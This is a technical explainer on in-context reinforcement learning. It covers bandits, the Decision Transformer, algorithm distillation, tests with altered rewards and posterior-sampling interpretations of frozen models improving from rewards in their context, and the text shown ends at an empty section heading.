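# In-context reinforcement learning: whether a model with fixed weights can improve against a reward or goal given only in its context

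## How a model with fixed weights can be given a goal or a reward

In in-context reinforcement learning, a trained model's behaviour improves while its weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. Only the model's context changes, which is the text or other data it reads before producing its next output. The model's actions and the rewards that follow them accumulate in the context, and in some systems the later actions are better than the early ones. Researchers first found this in small networks trained on simple games. Many now use the same name for large language models that retry a task with their earlier scores in the context. Researchers dispute whether the rewards cause the improvement, because scores can rise over repeated attempts for several other reasons.

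### Rewards, policies and the bandit

In reinforcement learning, an agent (any program that makes choices) learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and its task is to collect as much reward as possible. The standard small example is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Suppose a machine has two arms, where arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4 and arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7. Otherwise the reward is 0. The agent has 100 pulls and does not know the probabilities.

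A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses. The return is the sum of the rewards. Tossing a coin each time is a policy with an expected return of 55, while always pulling B has an expected return of 70. The difference of 15 is the coin-tossing policy's regret, because it pulls the worse arm about 50 times and loses 0.3 on average each time.

A bandit presents the same situation before every pull. In most problems, the agent observes a state, such as its position in a maze, and its actions change that state. An episode is one attempt, from the start until the environment resets. One walk through the maze is an episode, and so is each pull of a bandit.

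The bandit already contains the problem of exploration. Say the agent has pulled A three times and won twice, and has pulled B once and won nothing. A greedy agent would now stay with A for a long while, and it would be wrong. UCB1, a standard rule, adds a bonus for ignorance to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the larger total. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, write the total for arm $i$ at pull $t$ as

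$$\hat{\mu}_i + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{T_i}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the arm's average so far, $T_i$ the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $c$ an adjustable constant. With $c = 1$ and the fifth pull coming up, A gets 0.67 + 1.04 = 1.70 and B gets 0 + 1.79 = 1.79. The rule tries B again. As the pulls mount up the bonus shrinks, and the agent turns from exploring to exploiting what it has found.

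Longer tasks add the problem of credit assignment, or working out which of many earlier actions led to a late reward. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Decision Transformer* with a game called Key-to-Door. The agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door. It is rewarded for reaching the door only if it picked up the key, and nothing in between indicates that picking up the key mattered.

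### Learning in the weights and learning in the context

An ordinary reinforcement learning program stores what it learns in its weights, $\theta$. Its policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. After some experience, the program computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the expected return, and moves the weights that way. It can then discard the record of the experience, since its effect is in $\theta$.

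In the other arrangement, the policy takes a second input, the context $C$. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write this policy as $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, C)$. After three pulls, $C$ might hold "A, 0; B, 1; B, 1", and after fifty pulls it holds fifty such pairs. The weights $\theta$ stay constant throughout, so emptying $C$ returns the agent to where it started. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, call the two arrangements in-weights and in-context learning, terms they take from earlier work on sequence models.

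A fixed function can learn if its input includes a record of what has happened so far. UCB1 uses the same formula at the first pull and at the hundredth, but it does better at the hundredth because the counts and averages fed into it are more informative. Laskin and colleagues use this idea to define an algorithm as a policy that takes as input a history long enough to span several rounds of learning. A frozen network that reads its whole history and outputs an action therefore has the right inputs and outputs to be a reinforcement learning algorithm. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given network computes anything like UCB1, or something that takes less computation and has the same effect on familiar tasks.

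### Words, rewards and target returns

People can put an objective into the context in several forms. The most familiar is a description in words, such as "find the arm that gives a reward more often and keep pulling it". A model that follows instructions then has a goal before the first pull, but no information about which arm gives a reward more often.

A context can instead show rewards attached to past actions, as in the list of pulls above, without stating the goal. The model then has to treat the numbers as something to increase. An agent trained to maximise such numbers will do this without being told. A general language model may not, so experimenters often add an instruction. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) did this with ScienceWorld, a text game based on elementary-school science. The prompt contained the model's earlier episodes with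 their returns, along with an instruction to imitate the high-return episodes and avoid repeating the others.

The remaining form is a request for a particular result, and the Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues is its best-known example. They started from a fixed store of recorded episodes and labelled every step with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode:

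$$\hat{R}_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict each recorded action from the return-to-go, the state and the preceding steps. To use the trained model, a user enters a starting state and a desired return, say 90, and the model outputs an action. If that action earns a reward of 5, the target drops to 85, and the process repeats until the episode ends.

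This works better than one might expect. Chen and colleagues trained one model only on random walks through a small graph, with a reward of −1 for every step short of the goal, and by conditioning on the highest possible return they got shortest paths out of it. In Key-to-Door, random play succeeds 3.1% of the time. A Decision Transformer trained on 1,000 random episodes succeeded 71.8% of the time, against 1.4% for a model that imitated all the episodes alike. A model that imitated only the successful episodes reached 69.9%, so on this task the target return did roughly the work of a filter on the data. (On Atari games, where the training data were scarcer, filtering did much worse than conditioning in most of the games tested.)

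However, the model is not improving by trial and error. Its gain over the random walks came from training. If it misses its target of 90 and tries again, the second episode begins with the same starting state and the same target, and in most of the Atari games the context covers only the last 30 steps. Nothing about the failure carries over, so the model draws its actions from the same distribution on the hundredth attempt as on the first. On an unfamiliar bandit, the model cannot tell from a request for 70 wins in 100 pulls which arm to pull.

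A longer context alone would probably not fix this. Laskin and colleagues suggest that models of this family fail to improve because their training data don't show learning in progress, either because the recorded agents had already finished learning or because the context was too short to show any progress. Moeini and colleagues exclude the Decision Transformer from their survey because it does not improve as its context fills. They also cite a proof that, without strong assumptions, a model with a single episode in its context cannot do better than the policies that produced its data.

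Conditioning on a high return is less reliable when rewards are random. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives a reward of 0.6, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Every recorded return of 1 came from the second arm, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 will choose that arm and average 0.1. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) explains why Decision Transformers fail in environments with this kind of randomness, and *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) lists the same weakness among the known limits of conditioning on high returns.

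### The recurrent agents of 2016

Agents that do improve from rewards in their input, with frozen weights, are older than the Decision Transformer. Two groups described them within the same month. Duan and colleagues called their method RL² because it uses one reinforcement learning algorithm to produce another. They drew a task at random, such as a bandit with new probabilities, and let a recurrent neural network play it. Such a network has a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at every step and uses as memory. At each step the network received its last action, the reward, the task's new state and a flag that marked the end of an episode. The researchers kept the hidden state between episodes of the same task and reset it when the task changed. Over many tasks, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the weights to raise the total reward across all the episodes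 of a task.

That last choice produces exploration. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that exploring early raises the agent's total reward because several more episodes on the same task will follow, even though the agent gets no reward for exploration itself. In a maze with a hidden target, for example, the best plan is to search during the first episode and walk straight to the target in the others.

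After training, the network did about as well as hand-designed bandit rules. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, it collected an average of 83.5, against 82.4 for UCB1, 82.8 for the Gittins index (a rule that is optimal under certain conditions) and 49.9 for random pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected less than the Gittins index, 438.9 against 463.7. Duan and colleagues then trained the same network to imitate recorded play by the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index. The network could evidently implement the better algorithm, but the slow outer training had not produced it.

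Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a similar network on 20,000 two-armed bandits and tested it on 300 new ones with the learning rate set to zero, which kept its weights fixed. It had lower regret than UCB1, though higher than the Gittins index. When they removed only the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance. Bandits are especially well suited to this test because the pulls alone carry no information about the arms, so any improvement has to come from the rewards.

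Moeini and colleagues trace the behaviour to the two papers of 2016 but credit Laskin and colleagues with the term "in-context reinforcement learning", which came in 2022. Laskin and colleagues also replaced the slow outer reinforcement learning with prediction. They trained a transformer to predict the actions in other agents' learning histories, and named the method algorithm distillation.

### What else could raise the score

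Here, reinforcement learning means that behavior changes in response to rewards, so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely and other actions become less likely.

Recognizing a known task can look like learning a new one. Wang and colleagues included a set of bandits in which one arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, so only two bandits are possible. A single win on arm A makes it 90% likely that A is the better arm. An agent trained on this set only needs to identify which of the two bandits it is facing and play the strategy it has already learned for it. Its score rises steeply, but it may fail on a third bandit. Moeini and colleagues report a similar hypothesis about early recurrent agents, which did well only on tasks similar to their training tasks. The hypothesis is that the network finds the nearest training task and acts as if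 it were playing that one.

A model may also be imitating its context. Language models readily continue patterns, and an earlier attempt at a programming problem can provide the right format and part of a workable approach, regardless of the attempt's score.

A model may appear to improve only because the best of many tries is kept. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of $n$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For $q = 0.1$, that is 65% after ten tries and above 99% after fifty, even though later attempts are no more likely to succeed than the first.

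One way to tell these apart is to leave the attempts in the context as they are and tamper with the rewards. Kwon and colleagues did so with language models in three ways. They reversed the scale, so that on a programming task a pass rate of 0.9 appeared as 0.1; they substituted random draws from the rewards observed; and they deleted the rewards. They compared all of these with true rewards, and with sampling from a model that has no earlier attempts in view. The explanations predict different results:

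| Explanation | Rewards reversed | Rewards randomised | Rewards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Score falls to the no-context level or below it | No lasting gain | No lasting gain |
| Recognition of the task from its rewards | Model settles on the wrong task and the score falls | Recognition becomes unreliable | Model plays what suits the average training task |
| Recognition of the task from other clues | Gain survives | Gain survives | Gain survives |
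| Imitation of the context | Gain survives | Gain survives | Gain survives |
| Best of many tries, chosen by the true score | Best score so far still rises; average attempt stays flat | Same | Same |

When the rewards identify the task, changing them is not enough to show whether a model is doing reinforcement learning or recognizing a task from training. To tell the two apart, experimenters need tasks unlike those in training.

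*Reward Is Enough* (2025) showed language models their own scored attempts and reported that they performed worse when all the rewards were set to zero. But it plotted the running maximum, the best score up to each attempt, which cannot fall and usually rises even if the model learns nothing. Only the gap between the curves with and without true rewards can therefore show whether the rewards had an effect.

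Another difficulty is that false rewards can change the model's next attempt, which then enters the context, so after a few rounds the two conditions differ in much more than their rewards. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which every condition had the same five attempts in its context. They also derived a prediction about single attempts. If rewards steer the model, a high reward on an earlier attempt should make that attempt more likely to reappear, and a low reward should make it less likely. If the model instead imitates what is in its context, an earlier attempt should be more likely to reappear whatever its reward.

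There is some disagreement about what counts as reinforcement learning. Moeini and colleagues define it broadly enough to include imitation learning, so under their definition a model that copies good behaviour from its context would qualify. The experiments with altered rewards test the narrower claim that the improvement depends on the rewards.

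## Algorithm distillation: imitating the record of another agent's learning

Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a transformer only to predict other agents' actions, whereas the researchers of 2016 had trained their networks to earn rewards. When the frozen transformer started a new task with an empty context, its scores still rose from episode to episode.

### From learning histories to a frozen learner

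The procedure starts with ordinary reinforcement learning. Laskin and colleagues draw a task from a family, such as finding an unseen goal cell in a dark room. They train an agent on this one task until it does about as well as possible, and save every observation, action and reward from the first aimless episode to the last. That record is one learning history. For the next history, they draw another task and start again with an untrained agent. They call the algorithm that trains these agents the source algorithm.

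The histories are too long for a transformer to read whole, because its computing cost grows with the square of the length of its input. The researchers therefore sample stretches of $c$ consecutive steps, each long enough to span several episodes. They train a causal transformer on these stretches, which means that its prediction at each step uses only what came before. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

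$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big).$$

Here $n$ runs over the $N$ histories and $t$ over the steps of each. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded action $a_t$, given the current observation $o_t$ and the history $h_{t-1}$ of earlier observations, actions and rewards. If the agent has five possible moves, a model that gives each a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 at every step, and a model that gives 0.9 to the move the agent made has a loss of 0.11. The rewards appear only as part of the input $h_{t-1}$, so the loss does not depend on whether the recorded action was a good one.

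To test the model, the researchers freeze its weights, empty its context and give it a new task with no demonstrations. The model outputs an action, the environment returns a reward and a new observation, and all three go into the context. Once the context holds $c$ steps, the oldest ones drop out as new ones are added.

Imitation leads to improvement here because the imitated agent was improving. Suppose that in one episode from the middle of a history, the agent stumbles on the goal in the upper right of the room, and in the next it moves that way more often. The source algorithm keeps updating the agent's weights, so in the third episode the agent is slightly more likely again to move up and right. A model that predicted the third episode by averaging the agent's behaviour in the first two would slightly underestimate this tendency. It can lower its loss by predicting a policy somewhat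 better than the one in its context. When the model later acts, its predictions become actions that enter the context, and it then predicts a policy somewhat better than the one those actions show.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, worked out what a perfect predictor would do. For a context $x_t$, possible tasks $M$ and a source algorithm $\phi$, it would choose actions with the probabilities

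$$\pi^*(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P_\phi(M \mid x_t)\,P_\phi(a_t \mid x_t, M).$$

The predictor computes the probability of each task given the context, then averages what the source algorithm would do across tasks, weighted by those probabilities. If the context contains everything the source has observed, the source's next action depends only on that record, so the task drops out of the formula and the perfect predictor is the source algorithm itself. If part of the record is missing, the predictor has to use its knowledge of the task family to infer what the source would have learned by now.

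### The tasks and the baselines

Laskin and colleagues chose tasks in which the agent has to find out by trial and error what earns a reward. The episodes are short enough for several to fit in the model's context.

| Task | What differs between tasks | Reward | Source algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with 10 arms and 100 pulls | Which arms tend to give rewards | From the arm pulled | UCB |
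| Dark Room, 9 × 9 cells | The goal cell (81 possibilities) | 1 each time the agent reaches the goal | A3C |
| Dark Room (Hard), 17 × 17 cells | The goal cell (289 possibilities) | 1, once only | A3C |
| Dark Key-to-Door, 9 × 9 cells | The cells of the key and the door (6,561 possibilities) | 1 for the key, then 1 for the door | A3C |
| Watermaze | The position of a hidden platform, anywhere in the maze | 1 for finding the platform | DQN |

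A3C and DQN are standard reinforcement learning algorithms for training neural networks. In the three grid tasks, the agent observes only its own coordinates. Key-to-Door is a harder version of the game in the Decision Transformer experiments because the agent can't see the key or the door. In Watermaze, the agent sees a three-dimensional maze as a colour image from its own point of view and must navigate by the patterns on the walls. The researchers collected 2,000 histories for the grid tasks and 4,000 for Watermaze. The transformer had four layers, which is tiny by current standards.

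The researchers compared algorithm distillation with the source algorithm, started from scratch on each test task, and with RL², a recurrent method from 2016 that they trained for a billion steps and treated as an approximate upper bound. The most informative comparison was with expert distillation, which uses the same transformer with the same long context but trains only on the play of agents that have already mastered their tasks. Everything else is equal, so any difference between the two methods must come from the record of learning.

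### What the experiments found

Algorithm distillation improved within its context in every environment. Its final scores matched those of RL² on the grid tasks and came within 13% of them on Watermaze. Expert distillation's scores stayed flat or fell in both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze, but rose slightly in Key-to-Door. Laskin and colleagues attributed this rise to the game's random starting positions, which sometimes place the agent close to the key.

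In the grid tasks, the goal changes from task to task and the model can learn its location only from the reward, so the improvement must depend on the reward. The same reasoning applied to the bandit tasks of Wang and colleagues. It is weaker for Watermaze, where the platform visibly rises once the agent has found it.

In the bandit experiment, the odd-numbered arms were better 95% of the time in training, with the pattern deliberately reversed at test. Algorithm distillation and RL² both learned reliably on bandits like those in training, but only algorithm distillation did so on the reversed bandits, where it scored nearly as well as UCB. Ma and colleagues' formula suggests why. If the context contains all the pulls so far, the perfect predictor of UCB's choices is UCB itself, which has no preference for odd arms, however often they were better in training. RL², by contrast, was trained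 to earn rewards on bandits where favouring the odd arms helped.

Learning first appeared when the context was about as long as one episode, and near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes. Ma and colleagues tested what happens in a bandit when the useful part of the record drops out of the context. They let their models pull arms 50 times, inserted random actions with zero reward, and then had the models continue on the same bandit. A model with a short context lost its earlier results and had to explore again. A model with a long context handled 50 inserted steps, the number in its training data, but did much worse with 100 or 200. Their own design, which compresses older experience into a small set of memory tokens, performed about as well as UCB at those longer delays.

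But a longer context does not always help. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested a version of algorithm distillation on tasks where the agent must also keep penalties low, for instance from stepping on hidden obstacles. It performed worse with longer contexts, which they attribute to the difficulty of assigning credit over long stretches of a fixed dataset.

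Whether the model learned in context also depended on the number of training tasks. On Key-to-Door, Laskin and colleagues found no in-context learning after training on 1, 9 or 18 tasks. They found some with 37 to 151 tasks, and the best models had trained on 1,212 or 2,424. Architecture and model size mattered less. Transformers of every size they tried learned in context, and so did a recurrent network, though less well.

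A further experiment started each model with a context of episodes from a source agent at some stage of its training, anywhere from near-random to near-expert. The model trained by expert distillation improved slightly and then plateaued. The model trained by algorithm distillation kept improving until it was close to the optimum, and it got there sooner when the starting episodes were better. Imitation of the context could largely explain the first model's behavior, but not the continued improvement of the second, which was trained on learning histories.

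### Why the copy can learn faster than its source

On a new task, algorithm distillation needed far fewer episodes than the source algorithm it was trained to imitate. Most of this speedup comes from how the researchers recorded the learning histories.

A3C ran 100 copies of the agent, called actors, in parallel and used all their experience to update one set of weights. Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's record separately. Suppose A3C needs 50,000 episodes in total to master a room. Each actor plays 500 of them, so its record shows an agent going from aimless to expert in 500 episodes. A transformer that imitates this record at the recorded pace will also take about 500 episodes. The record leaves out the other 99 actors' episodes, which contributed to the improvement, so the transformer has to make up for them with the knowledge of the task family stored in its weights.

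The researchers then got the same effect with a single actor by leaving episodes out. They trained A3C on 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept every tenth episode, which left histories of 200 episodes. The agent in these histories improves about ten times as fast per episode as A3C did. The model trained on them learned much faster than A3C.

*Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) reports that skipping too much of the histories makes in-context learning unstable, while skipping too little requires more computation and can make the model learn more slowly.

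The comparison also leaves out the training needed to produce the histories. The single-actor experiment used about 4.1 million episodes of source training before the transformer's first test task, whereas A3C starts each task with no prior training on rooms, keys or doors. The source algorithm also ended with slightly higher performance than the transformer, but it used a separate set of weights for each task, while the transformer used one set for all of them.

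### Would a simpler rule do as well?

Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the tasks can be solved without a learned optimiser, which some readers took these results as evidence of. The Dark Room tasks, he noted, differ only in which cell contains the goal. One visit reveals the location, so an agent can do well by wandering until its context contains a reward and then returning to the cell where it received it. He suspected that the trained model had learned roughly this rule, with a few refinements such as playing badly when the context looks like a beginner's record.

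Marks's rule does very well in Dark Room, where the agent starts each episode in the centre of the grid and has 20 steps. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) describes the task as giving a reward of 1 for every step on the goal. With this reward, if the goal is two cells up and three to the right, an agent that walks straight there and stays is rewarded on each of steps 5 to 20. Its return is 16, the most that any policy can get. An agent that crosses the goal once while wandering gets 1, so with Marks's rule the return can jump from 1 to 16 between one episode and the next.

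The published learning curves rise more gradually, but they are averages over 100 runs, so their shape is not evidence that individual runs learn gradually. If a wandering agent has a one in ten chance of finding the goal in any episode, 65% of the runs will have found it after 10 episodes and 96% after 30. The average return then climbs smoothly, to about 10 after 10 episodes and about 15 after 30, even though each run makes one sudden jump.

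Marks's account also covers the failure of expert distillation. An expert reaches the goal in every episode, so the training data never show what to do after a failure. The model can predict the expert well by going wherever the earlier episodes went. In a new room, it picks some cell and finds nothing there. Its context now shows an agent walking to that cell, so it goes there again. Laskin and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the lack of exploration in the training data. The two explanations are compatible, and neither requires that the successful model run a general learning algorithm.

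The experiment with prefilled contexts fits the objection less well, because the model improved faster when the context contained better play. If a single reward in the context were enough, the model should play almost perfectly after seeing one success, however poor the rest of the play was. Poor play contains fewer successes, which could explain some of the difference, and Marks's refinement about clumsy contexts could explain the rest. But the refinement makes the rule hard to refute, since a model that matches the skill in its context and then plays slightly better is close to what Laskin and colleagues claim to have built.

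In Key-to-Door the rule needs one part for the key and another for the door. It also has to work from any starting cell, so replaying an earlier sequence of moves won't work. This is still a small extension. Laskin and colleagues stress that their model had seen fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 tasks, but a training set of 1,212 tasks uses each of the 81 cells about 15 times for the key and 15 times for the door. Mostly, only the combination of cells is new at test. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues make a related point about Dark Room, using a chessboard as an example. If the training goals lie on the black squares, a model can reach a goal on a white square by interpolating between policies it has already learned. The objection leaves open how the model searches for the door once it has the key, because "wander about" barely describes that search.

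The switched bandit is the hardest case for Marks's rule. A bandit has no place to return to, so the closest equivalent is to repeat an arm after a win and change arms after a loss. On a bandit with two arms that give a reward with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, this puts two thirds of the pulls on the better arm. The average reward is 0.60 per pull, against 0.55 for choosing at random and 0.70 for always pulling the better arm. The strategy also stops improving almost at once, because it keeps no count of past results. A model that scores nearly as well as UCB on ten arms is probably doing something closer to counting, unless the arms are so unequal that one win is enough to identify the best. But the model that plays bandits learned from bandit histories, so its success is not evidence that the model trained on Dark Room computes anything similar.

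Marks's rule depends on reward and would stop working if the rewards in the context were scrambled, so an agent that follows it is doing reinforcement learning in the narrow sense. The dispute is over how general the learned procedure is. Marks said he would change his mind if a model trained only on Dark Room learned a different kind of task in context, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes. These experiments did not include such a test.

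### Changing the learning histories

Collecting histories from thousands of training runs takes a lot of computation, and the resulting ability to learn in context can be fragile. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) warns that it can fade as training continues, with the model relying more and more on what its weights already contain. A recent survey, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), calls the distribution of histories "the critical design variable". Several groups have changed only the histories, and their results also help show what the model learns from its data.

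Zisman and colleagues generated training records without using learning agents. For the grid tasks, they used a demonstrator that knows where the goal is and made it act at random with probability $\varepsilon$. They started with $\varepsilon = 1$, so that the first moves were entirely random, and lowered it slightly after every step until the demonstrator played perfectly. The resulting record looks like a learning history, but the demonstrator improves on a fixed schedule, regardless of the rewards it receives. A transformer trained on these records still learned to find unseen goals in Dark Room, Key-to-Door and Watermaze.

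This casts doubt on the idea that the model has to learn a procedure for improving policies, since the data contain none. The data do link past rewards to the demonstrator's next move, because both depend on where the goal is. A model can use that link by inferring the goal's location from the rewards and then heading for it, as in Marks's rule. The random early moves provide the exploration this requires.

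Zisman and colleagues also tried demonstrators that never became good. In Dark Room, they stopped lowering $\varepsilon$ when the demonstrator reached about 40% of the best possible return. The trained model averaged 14.08, compared with the demonstrator's 6.36. The model also outscored its demonstrator in Key-to-Door (1.74 to 1.0) and Watermaze (0.92 to 0.52). Part of the explanation may be that the demonstrator's random slips go in all directions while its intended move stays the same. A model that picks the most probable action would leave out the slips, whereas one that reproduced the demonstrator's probabilities exactly would make the same mistakes. But when the Key-to-Door demonstrator reached only 15% of the best return, the model learned to fetch the key but never learned to find the door, probably because the data contained too few examples of reaching it.

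The speed of the apparent learning also had an optimum. Zisman and colleagues held the amount of data constant and spread the fall in $\varepsilon$ over 200 to 10,000 episodes per goal, and 2,000 worked best. Faster schedules left too little exploration to imitate. When the schedule was slower, they thought, the change from one episode to the next was too small for the model to detect within its context. Dropping nine out of ten episodes from a slow learner's history helps for the same reason.

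Histories made by adding noise to optimal play are a poor substitute for real learning histories when the test tasks lie outside the range of the training tasks. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues placed goals and obstacles mostly near the centre of the map in training and mostly near the edges at test. The noisy histories did not prepare the model for this shift, which the researchers attribute to a lack of variety in the behaviour shown. Real learning histories did better, at least in the grid version of the task, but the model needed many of them and acted at random when trained on a small dataset.

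Another approach keeps the real histories and selects among them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, gave each history a score for improvement and a score for stability:

$$\text{Improvement} = \frac{\bar R + (R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}})}{2R_{\max}}, \qquad \text{Stability} = 1 + \frac{\bar R_D}{R_{\max}}.$$

$\bar R$ is the average return over the history's episodes, $R_{\text{high}}$ and $R_{\text{low}}$ are its highest and lowest returns, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest return available in the task. $\bar R_D$ is the average size of the drops from one episode to the next, counted as a negative number. A history with returns of 0, 4, 2 and 10 in a task with a maximum of 16 scores 0.44 for improvement and 0.88 for stability. Chen, Zhang and colleagues added the two scores and resampled each task's histories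 so that those with a higher sum appeared more often and the worst one did not appear.

Across four grid tasks, this filtering raised the average return of algorithm distillation during testing by 8.8%. When the researchers replaced 30% of the source agents with agents that acted at random, the gain grew to 27.8%. Much of both averages came from Dark Room, where the gains were 25.1% and 90.7%. The average gains on the other three tasks were about 3% and 7%, and each result comes from only three training runs. On eight robotic manipulation tasks, the average gain was 11.7%, ranging from a loss of 0.4% to a gain of 43.5%. Filtering evidently protects the model from bad data but helps less when the data are already sound.

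Selection cannot add behaviour that no source agent ever showed. In Ma and colleagues' Key-to-Door experiments, the source agents played poorly, which limited both standard algorithm distillation and their own version of it. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) write more generally in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that the model "can only learn the behavior its histories show". Instead of recording learners, they therefore wrote a teacher that behaves the way they want the model to behave. In the navigation tasks, the teacher searches until it receives its first reward, and from then on an expert controller returns it to the place where it found the reward. This is very nearly Marks's rule, deliberately built into the data. The teacher also has a cost budget and explores less when little of it remains.

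When trained on ordinary learning histories, the cost-limited version of algorithm distillation rarely reached the goal in a simulated driving task, and its returns stayed below zero in two running tasks. When trained on the new teacher's histories, it reached the goal in 49% of its final driving episodes and earned clearly positive returns in both running tasks. The earlier and later experiments also differ in other ways, so the new teacher may not account for all of the improvement.

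A cleaner comparison changed only the budgets in the training data. When every history started with the same budget, the model reached the goal in the driving task and a similar navigation task only about half as often as when the budgets varied. Varying the budgets also raised returns and lowered costs in Dark Room, but it raised costs in some other environments. The method's drawback is that researchers have to design the search routine, the expert and the switch between them separately for each environment.

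## Training on the best action, and learning as inference about the task

The hand-written teacher of Kwon, Moeini and colleagues combined a search routine with an expert, while Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) used only an expert in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They trained what they call a decision-pretrained transformer to predict the best action for a task from a sample of interactions with that task. Although the training labels never included exploratory actions, only the best ones, the frozen model explored new bandits about as well as UCB.

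### From a sample of interactions to the best action

To make a training example, the researchers draw a task and record some interactions with it, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. They then pick another state, the query state, and look up the best action there, which becomes the label. In Dark Room, the interactions are 100 random steps, the query state is any cell of the grid, and the label is a step from that cell towards the goal. Training minimises

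$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{j}\log M_\theta(a^\star \mid s, D_j),$$

where $M_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the best action $a^\star$ in the query state $s$, and $D_j$ contains the first $j$ interactions. Because of the sum over $j$, the model trains on short samples as well as long ones.

Expert distillation also used experts' actions as labels, but its contexts came from experts too and never contained a failure. Here the context can come from random play, with the expert supplying only the label, so the training data also include the right responses to uninformative and discouraging evidence.

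On a new task, the frozen model again starts with an empty context. The researchers sample each action from the model's output probabilities and add the results to the context after each episode. When the model works from a fixed set of recorded interactions, they take its most probable action instead.

### Why predicting the best action leads to exploration

Many tasks could have produced the same interactions, and they may have different best actions. The loss is lowest when the model's output matches how often each action was the best one across those tasks:

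$$P(a^\star = a \mid s, D) = \sum_\tau P(\tau \mid D)\,\mathbf{1}[\pi^\star_\tau(s) = a].$$

Here $P(\tau \mid D)$ is the probability of task $\tau$ given the interactions, and the last factor is 1 if $a$ is the best action in state $s$ of that task and 0 otherwise. Drawing an action from this distribution is equivalent to drawing a task from $P(\tau \mid D)$ and taking its best action. This procedure is called posterior sampling, because a probability updated on data is called a posterior (the probability before the data is the prior). For bandits it is also called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson's 1933 paper.

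Suppose a bandit has two arms, and in training every probability of a win between 0 and 1 was equally likely for each arm. Arm A has now won 3 times in 4 pulls, and arm B once in 2. With a uniform prior, $w$ wins and $l$ losses give a posterior called Beta($w+1$, $l+1$), whose density at $x$ is proportional to $x^w(1-x)^l$. A's posterior is Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 2/3, and B's is Beta(2, 2), with a mean of 1/2. To find the probability that A is the better arm, multiply A's density at each $x$ by the probability that B lies below $x$, and integrate:

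$$P(A > B) = \int_0^1 20x^3(1-x)\,(3x^2 - 2x^3)\,dx = \frac{5}{7}.$$

An ideal model therefore pulls A with probability 5/7 and B with probability 2/7. It sometimes pulls B because B was the better arm in two sevenths of the training bandits with this record. If it pulls B and loses, its probability of pulling A rises to 5/6, and if it wins, that probability falls to 25/42, or about 0.60. As results accumulate, the posteriors narrow and the model settles on one arm.

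This kind of exploration does not depend on how many pulls remain. On the last pull, information about B is useless and B's expected reward is 1/6 lower, but the model still pulls B two times in seven. RL² is trained to maximise total reward, which favours a network that stops exploring near the end.

Reversing the rewards in the example gives A one win in four pulls and B one in two, which lowers the probability of A from 5/7 to 2/7. Removing the rewards makes the arms equally likely, provided that whoever chose the recorded pulls did not know which arm was better. Lee and colleagues call such data compliant, meaning that each recorded action may depend on earlier results but not on hidden knowledge of the task. How often an action appears in compliant data is not in itself evidence that it is good, so an ideal predictor gains nothing by copying the actions in its context.

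They broke this condition in one experiment by adding extra pulls of the best arm to the training contexts. The resulting model behaved like a rule that penalizes uncertainty, and so prefers arms with many recorded pulls. Whether such a model treats the choices in its context as evidence about which arm is best therefore depends on how its training contexts were collected.

For tasks with several steps per episode, the match with posterior sampling is only approximate. Posterior sampling draws one task at the start of an episode and follows the best policy for that task throughout, whereas the model draws again at every step. In a dark room, it could step towards a possible goal in one corner and then towards another in the opposite corner. The proof by Lee and colleagues covers a modified model that also receives its own earlier states and actions from the current episode, which keeps its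 choices consistent, but the experiments used the simpler version.

### What the experiments found

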